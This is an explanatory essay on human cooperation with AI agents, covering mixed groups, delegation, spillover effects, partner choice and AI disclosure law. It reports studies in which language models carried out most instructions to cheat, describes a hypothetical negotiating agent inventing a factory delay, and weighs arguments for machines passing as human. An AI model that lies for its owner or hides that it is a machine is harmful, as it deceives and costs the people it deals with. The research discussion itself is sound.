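None of these methods showed people how a machine arrived at its decisions. The three GPT-4 personas ran on the same model, so their reasoning was equally hidden, and process opacity can't explain why cooperation with them differed widely.

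Hiding the agents' identity didn't change the main results either. Half of the students knew only that their partners might be humans or machines, and fair agents did as well with them as with students who knew what their partners were.

Conversation probably made GPT-5.2's motives clearer to people, since it told them its rule and then mostly kept to it. Participants in the Coins game got similar information by watching, which can work when a machine's behaviour shows its goal. The buyer dealing with Sam sees only a proposed date, which is much weaker evidence of a motive than a stolen coin.

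Rewards and punishments change what each choice is worth. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, they did so without giving participants more information about the supposed machines' goals or reasoning. The personas changed how the machine behaved. People could learn about this behavior over ten rounds, but the researchers didn't describe it beforehand.

It is still unclear how much of conversation's effect comes from information, but a fairly simple experiment could answer the question. Some participants would receive a single message stating the machine's rule and be unable to reply. Others would chat freely with a machine that never mentioned its rule. If the message alone produced most of the 35-point increase, people mainly needed to know what the machine would do, whereas if the chat did, they mainly needed a chance to make a promise.

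## What happens in mixed groups and when people delegate to machines?

Most of the experiments described so far paired people with a single machine or put them in a group where all the other members were supposedly machines. Outside the laboratory, an AI agent often joins a mostly human group or acts on behalf of one of the group's members. People may then care less about the agent being a machine than about what the rest of the group does or whom the agent represents.

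### One machine among three people

Nico Mutzner, Taha Yasseri and Heiko Rauhut tested the first possibility in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*. Three people and a bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split the total equally among the four, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. The researchers told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

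The researchers had predicted that people would give less when the fourth player was labelled an AI. Among 236 participants, those in groups with a supposed AI gave an estimated 0.4 tokens fewer, with a 90 percent interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given a lot, whether or not the fourth player was labelled an AI. Each participant then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group, and the label made no detectable difference there either.

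Because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, Mutzner and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which can rule out differences larger than a chosen limit. It ruled out any difference larger than 5 tokens. The test would be more convincing if they had chosen that limit before collecting the data. Their analysis also treats participants as independent, but the participants played in about 80 groups whose members influenced each other, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

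Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations here, compared with about 0.2 for the ten-point penalty in the false-label experiment and 0.09 for the average penalty across economic games. The result is therefore compatible with a penalty of ordinary size. One would also expect a smaller effect when only one partner in three is a machine.

More surprisingly, the bot's behaviour made no clear difference either. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing adds 37.5 tokens to everyone's earnings in every round, yet people gave about as much alongside the free-riding bot as alongside the generous one. The researchers controlled no other part of the group's behaviour, so the remaining evidence that people followed the group is a correlation between what the others gave in one round and what a participant gave in the next.

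Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had been generous. Anyone who wanted to punish a selfish machine or take advantage of a generous one couldn't tell which it was. Mutzner and colleagues added "bounded" to the revised paper's title for this reason, and its subtitle specifies "anonymous aggregate feedback". They point out that many real groups work this way, including markets and large online communities.

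Hidden contributions can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the experiment on rewards and punishments, people who thought all three partners were machines gave less even when they saw only the total. The human majority may also matter, since a player who holds back to avoid benefiting a machine also leaves two people with less money. No experiment has yet varied both the number of machines and the visibility of their contributions.

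### What people earn by sharing with a machine

When everyone can see who did what, people also have their reputations to consider. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues studied this in a small artificial society with four roles, in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023). A helper could split some money equally with a beneficiary or keep it all. A punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish helper lose half of theirs. A trustor then saw what the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to send that player in a trust game.

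People played all the roles in some groups, while in others the beneficiary was a bot.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Share of their money trustors sent to a helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of their money trustors sent to a helper who hadn't shared | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |

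Sharing with a person raised trust in the sharer by 54 percentage points, while sharing with a bot raised it by 36. Most of the difference came from leniency towards people who had given the bot nothing. Punishing someone for not sharing raised trust in the punisher by 21 points when a person had been denied a share, but by only 5 when a bot had.

Helpers who think ahead therefore have less reason to share with a machine than with a person, even if they don't care about the beneficiary in either case, because sharing earns them less trust and refusing carries a smaller risk of punishment. But the experiment doesn't show that helpers shared less for these reasons. When they explained their decisions, 47 percent of those paired with a person mentioned moral or other general principles, compared with 21 percent of those paired with a bot.

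Makovi and colleagues suspected that people weren't sure whether others thought one *should* share with a machine. In another experiment, they asked participants to guess how many others believed that helpers should share. Most guesses were too low. Participants who guessed higher also said they would reward sharing with more trust.

If uncertainty about the norm reduces trust, telling people that most others favour sharing should increase trust. Two further experiments tested this, with inconsistent results. In the first, the message raised the reward for bots that shared with people from 44 to 55 points, but didn't raise the reward for people who shared with bots. In the second, the reward for people who shared with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, while the reward for bots didn't clearly change. The researchers also excluded participants who didn't believe the message, and those who remained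 may already have been more willing to trust. So the correlation between trust and the perceived norm is well supported, but it is less certain that publicising the norm would change behaviour.

The two studies used different games, so visibility may not be the only reason the bot label mattered in one and not the other. But it is a plausible reason, because an action can harm someone's reputation only if others can trace it to them.

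### When a machine plays for you

Agents can also take a person's place in the group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the climate game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. In the 2022 study, groups that missed the target of 120 units had a 90 percent chance of losing their savings.

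Some participants picked one of five simple agents to play for them. Others programmed an agent by choosing its first contribution and how it would respond when the rest of the group gave more or less than a set amount. None of these participants could intervene once the game began. In a third condition, three people played alongside three programmed agents from groups that had been successful.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
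|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents picked by people | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents programmed by people | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Groups of agents did better than groups of people (20 of 23 against 8 of 12), but the samples are small. If delegation made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about one time in five. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that COVID-19 prevented more sessions with programmed and mixed groups.

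They suggest that delegation works as a commitment. Among groups with human players, those that missed the target tended to falter in rounds 4 to 6, when more of their members contributed nothing. An agent told to give 2 units every round would keep giving in those rounds. A finding by de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite, supports this explanation. People behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them, but they were just as fair when they had to write down in advance what they would do in every situation, so planning ahead seems to have helped even without a machine.

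Even so, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People who want to keep control may lose some of the benefit of commitment.

The mixed groups also provided a small test of prejudice against agents. People knew that half their group were agents but not which half. In the five groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, though the two halves had given almost the same. The researchers conclude that people wrongly see agents as more selfish. However, only 16 of 33 people in the successful groups thought the humans had contributed more, and the combined 28 of 48 is too close to half to establish a general bias. People may blame machines mainly when something goes wrong, but five failed groups are too few to be sure.

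### When delegation makes cheating easier

Delegation made people somewhat more cooperative in a game where selfishness could ruin them too. The results look very different when cheating simply pays. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten rolls of a die and earned 1 cent for a reported one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Some made the reports themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

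- They specified what to report for each possible roll. About 75 percent asked for honest reports.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. About 50 percent chose the honest set.
- They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15 percent chose full accuracy.

Ninety-five percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same percentages.

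The figure for the dial partly reflects how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" 14 percent of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much the reports were inflated. They argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly.

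Participants then wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a machine agent. In the die game, they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. In a second task, which involved declaring earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked human agents to declare 85 percent of the money on average and machines 83 percent.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about fairness had much less effect on most of the models. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are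 now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

The two studies on delegation are compatible. In the climate game, people chose an explicit rule for contributing, and cheating the group put their own savings at risk. In the die game, cheating took money from the experimenters, and people could set a dial without having to say what they wanted. A company that gives an agent a profit target is in a position more like that of the people in the die game.

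### Whose instructions is the agent following?

Someone who deals with a delegated agent doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve or what its owner wanted it to achieve, and the two can differ. For example, a supplier might tell Sam to "protect our margins" without thinking about lies, and Sam might then invent a delay at the factory. If asked whether it had told Sam to lie, the supplier would honestly say no.

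A human agent's conscience gives the other side some protection, because the agent may refuse to lie for the owner. Suppose that 20 suppliers in 100 tell their agents to misstate the schedule whenever that would benefit the supplier. If human agents obey such instructions 25 to 40 percent of the time, 5 to 8 of the suppliers will mislead the buyer. If machines obey 60 to 95 percent of the time, the number rises to between 12 and 19, even though the suppliers are no less honest. Real negotiations will have different rates, but the example shows why a buyer could reasonably be warier of Sam than of an employee without believing anything bad about AI. The buyer distrusts the supplier, whose dishonest instructions are now more likely to be carried out.

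In the die game, both kinds of agent also overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to report truthfully. An obedient agent is as trustworthy as the person instructing it, so the buyer would learn more from the supplier's record than from a general study of how cooperative Sam's model is.

A developer's training can also override the owner's requests, as when a model refuses to cheat. The buyer therefore has to guess the developer's aims too, though in this case the guess may be reassuring.

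### Does it change how people treat each other?

Machines in a group may also affect how its human members behave towards one another. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this in the remote-control driving experiment mentioned earlier. Pairs of drivers steered small robotic cars towards each other along a single road, ten times in a row. Drivers earned more the sooner they arrived, but lost time if they left the road to let the other pass. The fairest way to avoid a crash was to take turns giving way.

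Some cars automatically braked before an obstacle, some swerved at the last moment, and some did both. Half of the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The percentages below are the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
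| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking, mostly because it changed the game's payoffs. In the chicken game used earlier for automated cars, two drivers who both insist on going first get 0, and a driver who gives way to one who insists gets 17. If automatic steering prevents the crash and raises that 0 above 17, insisting is better whatever the other driver does. The players with automatic steering drove straight at each other and let the cars swerve, so they no longer needed to take turns. They earned more than those without assistance (65 cents a round instead of 56, among pairs with messages).

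Two other results are harder to explain this way. When the cars had both kinds of assistance, the automatic manoeuvre took more time than giving way, so taking turns would have saved time. People still rarely took turns, with or without messages.

In an additional experiment, the researchers changed the assistance after five rounds. When they switched automatic steering on, people quickly stopped giving way. When they switched it off, people didn't significantly return to giving way in the remaining five rounds. Shirado and colleagues see this as evidence that a lost norm takes time to rebuild.

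That may be true, but there were only 15 pairs in each condition. Those who began with automatic steering had also never formed a habit of taking turns, so they may have behaved like any new pair with too few rounds to form one. A better test would let people drive without assistance first, switch it on, and then switch it off again. In a follow-up with 240 people, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), participants reciprocated more when they drove real cars than virtual ones, but automatic steering outweighed this effect.

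The drivers dealt with the same person throughout, whereas Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied people who moved from a machine to a new partner. Across two experiments, 4,171 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program, which the researchers described as either a bot or a human. The program always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

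People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next person. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who thought they had played a human (odds ratio 0.48). At that ratio, someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 percent of the time would cooperate about 42 percent of the time.

The first partner's strategy also affected how people treated the next person. Their odds of cooperating were roughly three times as high after a tit-for-tat partner as after one that moved at random, and nearly twice as high after one that always cooperated. These effects didn't depend on whether the first partner was labelled a bot or a human. Taken together, the estimates imply that the odds of cooperating were about 1.5 times as high after a tit-for-tat bot as after a supposed human who moved at random. They were still lower than after a supposed human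 who played tit-for-tat.

In the first experiment, the second partner always came from the same condition, so people who had played bots were paired with each other. Each may have reacted to the other's lower cooperation, which would widen the gap between conditions. Harrell and Traeger removed this problem in the second experiment by pairing people regardless of their earlier partners, and they report carry-over across both experiments. They suggest that people feel less empathy when they deal with a bot and that some of this reduction persists. Participants in mixed groups showed no carry-over in their final prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because they had been playing mostly with people.

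All of these effects appeared within a single session. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, hypothesise that years of chatting with compliant machines could make people more demanding towards each other, which they call norm leakage. The evidence they draw on so far is short-term. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI affected the language teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. These findings make wider carry-over more plausible, but none of these outcomes measures cooperation in a social dilemma.

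### Do people learn to choose reliable machines?

If AI agents keep their word more often than people do, people who can choose their partners might come to prefer machines. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied such choices through experiments with 675 people in simulated societies of humans and AI agents. The agents were excessively prosocial, which the researchers consider common among AI agents. As their title indicates, people misjudged whom to trust and so chose partners less well.

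People can learn to choose better partners only if they know which partner treated them well. Suppose machines return a favour 90 percent of the time and people 60 percent, and half of all partners are machines. Someone who can't tell them apart sees favours returned 75 percent of the time and has no reason to seek out either kind. In the public goods game with one bot among three people, participants knew there was an AI in the group but couldn't see what it had done, so they couldn't have learned whether it treated them better than the people did.

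A wrong first impression can also persist because people never test it. Someone who expects machines to return a favour only half the time will choose people, who do so 60 percent of the time, and may never discover the mistake unless they try a machine for some other reason, such as a lower price.

Owners choose agents too, and they don't necessarily want the same ones. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports of die rolls, people preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A supplier may likewise prefer a version of Sam that exaggerates delays, as long as buyers can't trace the exaggeration or take their orders elsewhere.

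## Should machines have to say that they are machines?

The supplier might prefer not to mention that Sam is an AI. Disclosing it would let the buyer know whether Sam is a person or a machine, but could make the buyer less cooperative. In the false-label experiment, the "bot" label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

The issue became practical in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that booked tables by phone and imitated human speech, including the "ums" and "ahs". Critics called it deceitful. A law can require machines to disclose how they make decisions, that they are machines, or both. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues saw broad agreement on the first kind of transparency, but less agreement that machines should always reveal that they are machines.

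### The case for letting machines pass as human

If people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, and both sides do better by cooperating, then hiding that the partner is a machine could benefit everyone. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this with blind auditions, in which musicians play out of the jury's sight. Orchestras introduced blind auditions mainly to reduce discrimination against women, but they also helped orchestras hire better players whom prejudice might have excluded. People who accept not knowing whom they are judging might also accept not knowing whether their partner is a machine.

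The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Blind auditions make hiring fairer and more efficient, whereas concealing a machine may increase efficiency but harm people's dignity. A jury knows that the screen is there, but someone who answers a call from Duplex doesn't know that anything is hidden. A violinist's gender is irrelevant to how well she plays, but Sam's being a machine may matter to the buyer. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, for example, language models obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than human agents did.

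The promised benefit of concealment also depends on who receives the machine's points. Suppose a machine cooperates in a single round of the reference game, and concealment persuades its human partner to cooperate instead of defecting. The total rises from 37 points to 60, but the person's own score falls from 37 to 30. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the machine's points, and if nobody does, concealment only leaves the person 7 points worse off.

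In a repeated game, the person can also gain from concealment, because the machine may retaliate if they defect. This makes the case for concealment stronger in long relationships, but the person also has more time to discover that their partner is a machine.

### Consent and discovery

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines must decide whether the machines may pass as human. But a machine can't ask someone for permission to do so without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

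An online marketplace could announce that any trader may be a machine, without identifying which ones are. This would be closer to a blind audition, since everyone would know that identities were hidden. It might also preserve cooperation, because Dvorak and colleagues' participants treated a partner who *might* have used ChatGPT as well as they treated one who hadn't. But such a policy covers only people who have joined the marketplace, and a restaurant owner who answers a phone call from a machine hasn't agreed to one.

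Even a small risk of discovery can outweigh the benefit of concealment. Suppose a machine plays grim trigger in the repeated reference game, with a 0.8 chance of another round. It earns 150 points on average with a partner who also plays grim trigger and 68 with one who always defects. If 50 percent of partners cooperate with a known machine and 60 percent with one they believe is human, the machine can expect 109 points if it discloses what it is and 117 if it doesn't. But if cooperative partners who learn the truth defect from then on, a 5 percent chance of discovery between rounds is enough to eliminate the advantage of concealment.

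That assumes people react very badly to the discovery. If they merely treated the partner as they would any other machine, five in six cooperators would continue, and discovery would do much less harm. The false-label experiment can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because participants saw the same label throughout.

The drop in cooperation caused by disclosure isn't fixed either. The ten-point estimate comes from one bot that couldn't hold a conversation, and a short chat has since raised cooperation with a known AI by much more than ten points. Disclosure may even help in some situations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they needn't worry about embarrassing it. Requiring disclosure also gives companies more reason to build machines that people will cooperate with even when they know they are machines.

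In *Human bias burdens bots* (2019), el-Showk reports that Talal Rahwan, who led the false-label study, takes no position on the ethics but doubts that a blanket policy is always best. In the same article, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favours a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Even the narrower right would probably cover Sam, because a misleading delivery date can cost the buyer money.

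### Closeness under a human label

The strongest recent evidence that AI benefits from being labelled human concerns friendship rather than cooperation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany exchange written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. The questions were either small talk or personal, such as what their most treasured memory was. Participants thought the exchange was live, but either people or PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the partner's answers beforehand. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

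When the label was "human" and the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to actual humans (3.85). With small talk, the AI scored lower than the humans, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a later test with personal questions, the "AI" label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and participants wrote answers about 8 percent shorter.

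The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the evidence. The label reduced closeness on average across AI-written and human-written answers, but the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label wasn't significant (p = 0.155). Feeling close to someone is also different from cooperating with them. Participants played a trust game, but nearly half sent the maximum amount, so Kleinert and colleagues left the game out of their analysis.

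The human label hid both the use of a machine and the fact that the treasured memories were made up, since PaLM 2 had answered as six invented students. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than the human ones, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote this way. The researchers suggest that people hold back because confiding in a stranger is risky, whereas a language model faces no such risk.

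When a hidden machine cooperates in a game, its partner receives real points, but participants in this experiment felt close partly because of things that were made up. Kleinert and colleagues warn that people are far more likely to send money or reveal personal information to someone who seems to be a friend. Losing some of that closeness when a machine discloses what it is therefore helps protect people against fraud.

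### Why people hide their use of AI

Disclosure can also count against the person using the machine. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), workers earned a £1 bonus by correctly counting emojis in five pictures. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. Another 491 people each had 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying the workers' bonuses. Every penny they spent destroyed five pence of a bonus and gained them nothing.

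| What the worker did | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the model | 10% | 12% |
| Used it for one picture | 14% | 15% |
| Used it for three pictures | 25% | 24% |
| Used it for all five | 36% | 32% |

Workers without access to the model lost about 10 percent. A worker who used it for every picture could therefore expect to keep about 21 pence more by lying about it than by admitting it.

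Honest workers may lose out because other people lie. Workers who claimed never to have used the model lost slightly more than those the researchers had observed not using it, and Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to suspicion. The difference was only 2 percentage points, though, and the claimed non-users didn't fare significantly worse than workers without access to the model. If machines could freely pass as people, anyone who said they were human might face similar suspicion.

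It is less clear whether people were punishing the use of AI itself. The study had no comparison group of workers who got the answers from a friend or a cheat sheet, so participants may have resented anyone earning money without effort. Participants also differed more than the averages suggest. At least half destroyed 20 percent or less of the bonus of a worker who had used the model throughout. A freelancer who charges by the hour has more reason to worry about being punished than a supplier emailing a buyer, who may not care how much effort went into the email.

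### What the law requires

The European Union has largely decided in favour of disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them to inform those people that they are dealing with AI. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires clear notice by the first interaction at the latest. It exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public can use those systems to report a crime.

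This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains, but left the duty to inform people unchanged. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

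Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a notice buried in the terms and conditions doesn't satisfy the Act, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. The guidelines treat the use of AI as obvious only when an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt about it. They explicitly cover agents that negotiate contracts, so Sam would have to identify itself as AI to the buyer.

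But the duty doesn't apply if an employee is the buyer's main contact and properly reviews Sam's drafts before sending them. Nor does it apply if Sam deals only with the buyer's own AI agent and no person is meant to see the messages. Systems developed solely for scientific research are also exempt, which allows experiments that hide a partner's identity.

California's law is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. So a bot that passed as human but told the truth about its product would seem to be legal. The law has applied since July 2019, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it covers communications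 on public-facing websites and apps, so it might not apply to Sam's private emails.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the law by requiring bots to identify themselves at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025. That October, the governor signed a separate law that requires platforms to remind users that they are interacting with a chatbot, Newsday reported.

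| | EU, Article 50(1) | California, section 17941 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The company providing the system | The person using the bot |
| When does it apply? | Direct interaction with people, with exceptions | Deception aimed at a sale or a vote |
| Must people learn that it is a machine? | Yes | Disclosure avoids liability |
| Must they learn how it decides? | No | No |
| Must they learn its goals? | No | No |
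| Must they learn whom it acts for? | Not in the Act's text | No |

### What the label leaves out

The European Commission hopes that disclosure will help people decide how far to trust a system. A label alone gives them little help, because it shows that their partner is a machine but not whether the machine will do what it says. Even if people judged this better, they might still treat machines badly, since people also exploit machines they trust.

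The guidelines go beyond the text of Article 50 by stating that AI agents must also disclose the person they are acting for, so that people know who is accountable. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A California Assembly analysis describes a similar, older rule for automated phone calls, under which a live caller must first name the business that the call represents.

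Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are less selfish when a person receives the machine's earnings, so naming the person or company an agent acts for could reduce the downside of disclosing that it is a machine. The effect may be weaker for a company, but a buyer could at least use the name to look up the supplier's record.

Requiring agents to disclose their goals would be harder to justify. Buyers don't expect a human negotiator to reveal the lowest price the supplier would accept, and a supplier whose AI had to reveal it would be at a disadvantage against competitors with human negotiators. A rule against lying about those goals would be easier to defend, because Sam could still keep the supplier's lowest price secret but couldn't invent a factory delay.
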